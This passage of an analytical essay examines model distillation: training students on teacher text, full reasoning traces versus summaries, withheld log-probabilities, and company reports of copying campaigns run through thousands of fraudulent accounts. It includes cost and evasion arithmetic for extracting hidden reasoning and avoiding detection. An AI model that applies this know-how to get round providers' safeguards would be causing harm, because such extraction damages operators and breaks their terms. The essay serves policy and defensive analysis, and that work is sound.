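Training on a teacher's text also gives a student a good starting point for reinforcement learning, which needs no access to the teacher if a program can check the answers. Su and colleagues added reinforcement learning and raised their student's scores to 83.2, 75.6 and 61.6. When they also allowed the student 64,000 tokens per answer, it scored 90.5 on AIME 2024.

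In 2026, training on other models' text is routine even among well-funded developers. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* says that NVIDIA's latest Nemotron models were largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and that the Olmo models from the research institute Ai2 were distilled from a mix of open and closed models. The closed teachers may well have supplied only text. Few model families besides Nemotron have public data for the later stages of training, so outsiders can seldom tell how much of a strong new model's ability came from a teacher.

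### Better teachers on the same prompts

The choice of teacher can matter more than whether the student sees the teacher's probabilities. Su and colleagues had three teachers answer the same prompts from the OpenThoughts data, then fine-tuned a student on each teacher's answers.

| Teacher | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench V5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 62.7 | 53.1 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 67.7 | 50.0 | 50.9 |
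| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 73.5 | 64.6 | 53.1 |

Replacing QwQ-32B with the May version of DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher raised the student's scores by 9 to 11 points. In the matched comparisons on fixed text, adding soft targets did not raise any student's scores by that much. Text from the best model is therefore probably a better choice than full probabilities from a clearly weaker one.

The May version reasons for much longer than the January one, so its student trained on more tokens per prompt. Some of the benefit might come from length rather than from better reasoning. The two weaker teachers scored nearly the same on AIME 2024, and neither produced the better student on every test, so a small difference in teachers' scores doesn't show which one to copy.

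The result also seems to conflict with the pretraining experiments, where a stronger teacher sometimes made a small student worse. Those students had to match the teacher's whole distribution on ordinary web text, often with far too little capacity. An 8B student that has already finished pretraining can better follow a strong teacher's worked solutions.

Su and colleagues found that the source of the problems mattered about as much as the teacher. They trained students on 31,600 mathematics examples each, drawn from different numbers of sources that OpenThoughts had ranked by quality. The student trained on only the best source scored 40.8 on AIME 2024, while the one trained on a mix of the top ten scored 30.4. They think the weaker sources add errors and conflicting styles of reasoning, which a student with a fixed amount of training can't sort out.

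### Why traces teach so much

DeepSeek's paper includes a full training example that shows what a student gets from a trace. The problem defines S_n as the smallest possible value of a sum of square roots and asks for the one positive integer n that makes S_n an integer. A student trained only on the answer, 12, would have to work out the method, and could easily learn nothing except the number.

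In the trace, the teacher first pictures the sum as a path made of short diagonal segments. It then tries a standard method for finding a minimum under a constraint, and arrives at

S_n = √(n⁴ + 289)

The teacher doubts this result because it looks too simple, but accepts it after rechecking the steps. If S_n is an integer m, then (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289, and 289 factors only as 1 × 289 or 17 × 17. The teacher rules out the second, which would make n zero, and gets n = 12 from the first. Each step follows fairly easily from the one before, so a student can learn to predict the steps even if it could never have jumped straight to the answer.

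The amount of text also matters. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so it carries at most about 10 bits of information. DeepSeek's mathematics examples average 6,094 tokens, so even at half a bit per token, one example would contain about 3,000 bits. Much of that concerns wording rather than mathematics, but even a small fraction is far more than the answer alone.

The missing probabilities matter so little partly because the teacher is nearly certain of most tokens in long reasoning, so the text already contains almost all the information in the teacher's distribution.

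Traces can also show a student how to recover from mistakes, which polished answers rarely do. Reasoning models often make mistakes in their traces, detect them and try something else, so a student trained on this text sees examples of recovery without needing the teacher to score the student's own attempts. The mistakes in the traces are still the teacher's rather than the student's, so on-policy distillation should keep some of its advantage.

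#### Keeping only the correct answers

With only text and a way to check answers, developers can discard traces whose final answers are wrong. If a teacher solves a hard problem in 30 percent of its attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁶, or 99.7 percent. A student trained only on the successful traces learns from a more reliable source than the teacher's unfiltered output.

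The evidence is mixed on whether filtering out incorrect traces helps, though most developers assume it does. Su and colleagues trained some students on only the correct traces from a public mathematics dataset, and others on correct and incorrect traces together.

| AIME 2024 score after training on | Correct traces only | Correct and incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 45.0 | 40.2 |
| Hard problems | 45.6 | 47.3 |
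| Both | 44.6 | 42.9 |

Filtering raised scores by almost 5 points on easy problems and lowered them by a point or two on hard ones. AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench showed small differences in the same directions. Su and colleagues suggest that wrong attempts at hard problems help the student tell good reasoning from bad. That seems doubtful to me, since ordinary fine-tuning trains the student to imitate every trace without marking which ones failed. A simpler possibility is that a long attempt at a hard problem contains many good steps even if its final answer is wrong. The differences on hard problems are also small enough to be chance. Su and colleagues rated 88 percent of their data as hard and decided not to filter it.

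### Full traces against summaries

Many developers of closed models now show users only a summary of the reasoning, because full traces help others copy their models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts training on another model's reasoning among the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described an experiment on how much the full traces add. O’Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) summarises the result, and the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives the scores in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

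The teacher was a model of OpenAI's Astra class, working on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. Two students started from the same model. One trained on the summaries that users can see, and the other on the full traces. Both then had a small amount of reinforcement learning, and OpenAI tested them on two cybersecurity benchmarks while varying how much they could write. These are the percentages at the largest limit, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count:

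| Test | Stage | Summaries | Full traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 | +6.4 |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2 | 36.0 | +9.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 | +11.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6 | 38.4 | +7.8 |

The student trained on full traces scored 6 to 12 points higher in every row. As with the choice of teacher, this is a larger gain than soft targets usually add. The training tasks were defensive, but ExploitBench measures how well a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers, so the student had learned skills beyond the tasks in its data.

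The result could reverse at lower token limits. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, and after reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0 on ExploitBench, compared with 13.6 for the student trained on full traces. A student that has learned to reason at length probably runs out of tokens before it finishes. For someone who wants a cheap, fast model, full traces may therefore be less useful than the main result suggests.

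The experiment also can't separate the effect of the traces' content from the effect of their length. A full trace is much longer than its summary, so one student trained on far more text. A third student, trained on enough extra summaries to match that amount of text, would have shown whether the intermediate steps were responsible. OpenAI used a single student model and says it will test others. It also has a commercial interest in keeping its traces hidden, though none of the scores look implausible next to those of DeepSeek's students. O'Shei objects to hiding the traces because customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

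Reinforcement learning helped these students more than full traces did. It raised the summary-trained student's scores by 12 points on ExploitBench and 29 on SEC-bench Pro, to well above the full-trace student's scores before its own reinforcement learning. Synthetic traces can also partly replace hidden ones. Hiding a model's reasoning therefore means that someone copying it must either accept a weaker student or spend more to get an equally good one.

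## What withholding log-probabilities does to copying in practice

OpenAI and Anthropic hide their most capable models' full reasoning and mostly withhold log-probabilities too. Hiding the reasoning probably slows copying far more. The campaigns that companies disclosed in 2026 sought answers and reasoning traces, and rough estimates suggest that a copier without log-probabilities can make up much of the loss by buying more text. More text can't fully replace scoring access, which is the ability to get the model's log-probabilities for text the copier supplies.

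### What interfaces return

OpenAI's interface still offers log-probabilities as an option for messages the model writes, but mainly for models that answer without reasoning first. It returns them for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, according to *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*, a documentation page for one of OpenAI's client libraries. In a forum thread, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirms that requesting all 20 works on GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model.

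Reasoning models are more restricted. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message from the original GPT-5 models that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. Users could get log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 by turning reasoning off, but not reliably. In one user's tests, GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per position, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned one and gave a server error when the user asked for more. In a later test, GPT-5.4 returned 20, but its mini version still failed.

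The newer GPT-6.1 Sol has no setting that turns reasoning off, according to OpenAI's *Model guidance*. If OpenAI still withholds log-probabilities whenever a model reasons, GPT-6.1 Sol never returns them.

Anthropic's interface for Claude had no log-probability option as of 2025. Podivin found in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* that a request for log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash failed, and a reply on Google's forum confirmed that Gemini did not yet support them for requests in OpenAI's format. This doesn't show whether Gemini returned them for requests in Google's own format, or whether newer Gemini models do.

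These restrictions have tightened and loosened several times:

| OpenAI model or interface | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Yes, including for text the user supplied |
| GPT-3.5, early 2023 | Top 5 |
| GPT-4 at its release, 2023 | None |
| Chat interface, December 2023 | Up to 5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Up to 20 |
| o1-preview and later reasoning models | None while reasoning |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off | Some, with errors |

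The blogger zswitten guessed in 2023 that OpenAI hid GPT-4's log-probabilities to stop competitors from distilling it. OpenAI restored the log-probabilities within the year. Users in the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* say reasoning models have lacked them since o1-preview, the first of these models, but can't tell whether OpenAI chose this or it is a side effect of how the models work.

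Access to scoring, where a model returns log-probabilities for text the user supplies, has been cut back the most. On-policy distillation needs this access, and GPT-3's interface provided it. The log-probability option that OpenAI now documents covers only the model's own messages. A copier can still use it to collect truncated soft targets from some of OpenAI's weaker models, but not to score a student's attempts.

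### What the copiers were after

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) is the most detailed of several company reports on organised copying. It accuses three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 exchanges per account.

| Developer | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it sought |
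|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for answers, replies on politically sensitive topics that avoid censored content |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision and, later, reasoning traces |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use in long, multi-step tasks |

Anthropic doesn't mention log-probabilities, but this is weak evidence that copiers don't want them, since Claude's interface didn't provide them. The campaigns do suggest that three well-equipped developers thought text alone was worth running thousands of accounts to get. MiniMax also apparently cared more about which model it copied than about log-probabilities. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

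DeepSeek's grading requests partly replace scoring access. Claude judged answers against a written list of criteria, which Anthropic says let it serve as a reward model, the component that scores a student's attempts in reinforcement learning. A grade is much less detailed than a log-probability for every token, but any text interface can return a grade.

OpenAI made similar accusations. In February 2026, it told US lawmakers in a memo that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, which users don't normally see.

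*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on July 1. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, and the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when it says it shut the operation down. The prompts on those two days averaged four per user, far fewer than the 670 exchanges per account in Anthropic's figures, though the two numbers cover different periods and count different things. Four prompts from one user would be hard to notice without comparing accounts.

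OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people working for Moonshot AI. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for this. The company cited security reasons for not saying more.

All of these reports come from the companies whose models the copiers used. The companies can count prompts, exchanges and accounts, but they can't measure how much the copiers' models improved. Anthropic says that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and uses this to argue for restrictions on chip exports. Its post gives no measurement to support the claim. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats the size of the benefit as the central open question. Answering it would require comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with Claude's text and one without, which only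 the accused developers could do.

### Whether it counts as distillation

In June 2026 Salvatore Sanfilippo, creator of the Redis database, said it was impossible to distill a model through an API, the kind of paid programming interface that these campaigns used. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and Nathan Lambert both replied. Whether Sanfilippo was right depends largely on what "distillation" means, and Lambert's textbook had already noted that people use the word in two ways.

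Sanfilippo has a point if distillation means training a student to match the teacher's full next-token distribution, because a copier can't calculate the loss for that training from text alone. An interface that returns 20 log-probabilities allows an approximation, but the leading reasoning models apparently don't return even those.

Even under this narrow definition, withholding log-probabilities does not make copying impossible. A student trained on enough sampled text moves toward the same optimum as one trained on soft targets, so more text can partly make up for the missing log-probabilities. Hidden reasoning is a bigger obstacle because the text that providers sell does not include it.

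Most companies use a broader definition. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes distillation as training one model on another's outputs, and Anthropic's definition is nearly the same. By that standard, distilling a model through its interface is possible, since Stanford's Alpaca project did it with an OpenAI model in 2023.

A third claim, easily confused with the other two, is that nobody can reproduce a frontier model's abilities through an interface. Definitions can't settle this claim. DeepSeek's 32B student came close to its teacher in mathematics, but it learned from full reasoning traces that an outsider might not get. The 2023 models trained to imitate ChatGPT had only its visible answers and fell well short of it.

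The definition also affects how to read the campaign figures. Some of the exchanges Anthropic counted asked Claude to grade answers, and Anthropic says copiers also use models to write large numbers of tasks for reinforcement learning. A student trained with these grades or tasks never learns to predict Claude's tokens, so it isn't imitating Claude in the technical sense, even though Claude's output helped to train it. An estimate of how much missing log-probabilities hinder copying should leave such exchanges out, because log-probabilities would add little to them, but a policymaker worried about lost capabilities would want to count them.

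### What the extra text would cost

Suppose a copier wants 800,000 reasoning traces, about as many examples as DeepSeek used for its students, with an average of 8,000 tokens each. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the bill is

800,000 × 8,000 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $64,000

The price is realistic for some models. OpenAI's *GPT-5* page lists $10 per million output tokens. But the example assumes a teacher whose traces are visible, and a customer couldn't simply buy these traces from GPT-5 because it doesn't show its full reasoning.

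The table assumes that the copier can't see log-probabilities and makes up for them with more text. The multiplier is how many times as much text the copier needs. The accounts column uses Anthropic's average of about 670 exchanges per account. The last column assumes that the copier needs 30 days to collect the original 800,000 traces, collects at the same rate throughout, and has a 1 percent chance of exposure each day.

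| Multiplier | Traces | Total cost | Added cost | Accounts | Chance of finishing unexposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800,000 | $64,000 | – | 1,200 | 74% |
| 2 | 1.6 million | $128,000 | $64,000 | 2,400 | 55% |
| 5 | 4 million | $320,000 | $256,000 | 6,000 | 22% |
| 10 | 8 million | $640,000 | $576,000 | 12,000 | 5% |

The cost would stop a hobbyist or a small university group, but not a company that trains large models. The experiments on fixed text suggest a multiplier of roughly 1.4 to a little over 2, which adds around $25,000 to $70,000. Training costs less. At the processor prices assumed earlier, one pass over 6.4 billion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter student costs about $1,700, and ten times as much text would cost about $17,000.

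Exposure looks like the bigger problem for the copier, because the chance of avoiding it shrinks with every extra day. The 1 percent is made up, though, and the copier could keep the campaign to 30 days by using ten times as many accounts in parallel, although a larger network may be easier to spot. A ban also doesn't remove the answers already collected. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but the campaign produced over 13 million exchanges. That is more than the largest number of traces in the table, though many of those exchanges were probably much shorter than 8,000 tokens.

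The account numbers aren't out of reach either. Anthropic reports that a single reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

On-policy distillation has the largest multiplier, about 20, based on Thinking Machines Lab's extrapolation. Replacing it with purchased text would take 16 million traces, which would cost $1.28 million and, at the same rate, use 24,000 accounts. Coincidentally, Anthropic reported almost exactly these numbers of exchanges and accounts for the three campaigns together. A multiplier of 20 would be a serious burden, but copiers have already managed that many exchanges, though not necessarily that many tokens.

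The table understates the copier's difficulty in one respect, because its multipliers hold only if more text keeps helping. The copier also needs useful questions to ask. Eight million difficult problems with checkable answers are much harder to find than 800,000, and asking for ten answers to each problem adds less variety than asking about ten times as many problems. If the student's scores level off before it catches up, buying more text won't close the gap.

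### How other defences compare

Hiding the reasoning trace takes more away from a student than withholding log-probabilities does. In OpenAI's experiment, students trained on full traces beat students trained on summaries by 6 to 12 points at the largest token limit. Anthropic found a gap in the same range. 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that a model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, while one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8 percent. Both gaps are larger than the gains soft targets usually produced. We can't tell how much of the benefit Anthropic's summaries kept without the student's score before training, but the model trained on them still solved most of the problems.

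Operators can withhold log-probabilities more easily than reasoning traces. A model can write out its reasoning when asked, so an operator has to block each new way of asking. Models seem to be much worse at reporting their own probabilities. zswitten asked GPT-3.5 for its five most likely next words and compared them with the real five, which the interface still showed. On average, GPT-3.5 named about 1.4 of them. Its stated probabilities matched the real ones less well than a crude baseline that always gave the most likely word 57 percent. Someone could also estimate the probabilities by repeating a query many times, but doing this for every position in a long answer would be slow and expensive.

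Operators have had some success closing these leaks. O’Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. If those rates held outside the test, collecting 800,000 traces would have taken about 1.5 million attempts against the older model and 400 million against the newer one. The rates may well not hold, because an internal test can include only the attacks the testers know about.

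Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence from actual use suggesting that the company's new methods cut the amount of data harvested by 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports the same estimate as a 10- to 100-fold fall in reasoning tokens extracted.

If copiers kept trying as hard as before, collecting the same reasoning would take each of them 10 to 100 times the effort. The bottom row of the cost table, with a multiplier of 10, would then be the low end of what these safeguards achieve, while withholding log-probabilities probably achieves something closer to the row for 2. The comparison favors Anthropic, because it can count only the copying it detects. The estimate would be too high if copiers had found a method Anthropic hasn't noticed or had switched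 to another company's model. It also covers only reasoning, and a copier can still collect ordinary answers.

According to 许, Anthropic's defences include classifiers that block attempts to extract reasoning, tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying, and bans on tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. Anthropic also restricts how developers can reuse Claude's encrypted reasoning in long conversations.

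These measures also affect honest customers. The classifiers wrongly block fewer than one request in a thousand, 许 reports, but Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since September 24. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* warns that the new rules will require changes to some programs, especially those that shorten or edit a conversation as it goes on. Anthropic applied the rules only to new accounts on Claude Opus 5.5 and several other models, but to every API account on the later Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

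Account checks also deter legitimate customers. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use, and said companies had had mixed success in controlling misuse. Operators lose income too. 许 reports that Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from copiers and called the lost revenue meaningful. A trillion tokens equals 125 million traces of 8,000 tokens, so demand from copiers seems to be far above the amount in the cost example. However, much of this traffic may have been input, because a model processes its earlier steps again as it works through a long task.

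Withholding log-probabilities takes little work compared with detecting copiers, because the operator doesn't have to identify them, judge their prompts or update a classifier. It applies equally whether a copier has one account or 20,000. But it protects only the probabilities, so a copier can still buy text.

### What the restriction blocks

The best argument for withholding log-probabilities is that a copier could use them to score a student's own answers, which could be far cheaper than buying answers from the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that scoring a student's answers to 77,000 prompts replaced about 1.6 million teacher-written answers. If the student wrote four 8,000-token answers to each prompt and scoring cost $1 per million tokens, the scores would cost about $2,500. Buying 1.6 million teacher-written answers of the same length at $10 per million tokens would cost $128,000.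 Scoring would still be much cheaper if the estimate were several times too high.

This argument supports refusing to score supplied text, but it doesn't by itself justify hiding the log-probabilities of the model's own answers, which are much less useful for on-policy distillation. An operator could show those and still refuse to score supplied text, as OpenAI does with a documented option for its older models.

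If a provider refuses to score text, copiers can still train a discriminator on the teacher's answers, ask the teacher for written grades, or use an open-weight model as the scorer. They could also fine-tune a large open-weight model on the closed model's text, then use it to score a smaller student. Each step would lose something, and nobody seems to have measured how much. Even if the provider did score text, a tokenizer mismatch would often limit direct scoring.

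An operator may have good reason to hide log-probabilities even if doing so barely slows distillation, because they can reveal other things it wants to keep private. A model computes all its logits from a much smaller hidden state, so log-probabilities gathered over enough prompts can reveal the size of that state and, up to a change of coordinates, the output layer. That layer alone isn't enough to run the model. *Language Model Inversion* showed that next-token probabilities can also help someone reconstruct a hidden prompt, and they can expose more of the training data than text alone does.

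### What users lose

Some customers used log-probabilities to gauge how confident the model was and judge how far to trust its answer. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer describes doing this in a system that looks up documents and answers questions from them. The system lost this signal when the developer moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, and the developer asked other users what to use instead.

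Without log-probabilities, one can still estimate an answer's probability by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often that answer appears, but this takes many more requests. If the model gives an answer with probability 0.8, the estimate has a standard error of about 13 percentage points after ten requests and 4 after 100. With log-probabilities, a single request would give the exact probability of a one-token answer.

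Withholding log-probabilities can therefore hurt an honest user more than a copier, whose student model can average out the sampling noise over millions of token positions. A hospital or law firm checking one answer needs the probability of that answer, and text sampled for other questions doesn't help.

Withholding log-probabilities also limits researchers who evaluate models. They commonly score multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities a model gives to each option, which avoids marking it wrong for a badly formatted answer. Measuring how well a model predicts a document requires its log-probability for every token in that document. Outsiders can run both kinds of test on open-weight models, but not on a closed model whose interface returns only text.

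For reasoning models, withholding log-probabilities removes less information than it appears to. Once a model has concluded that the answer is 12, it usually gives the token "12" a probability near 1, whether or not its reasoning was sound, so the log-probability mainly shows that the model copied its conclusion correctly. A user who wants to know how often the model would reach the same conclusion has to rerun the reasoning, with or without log-probabilities.
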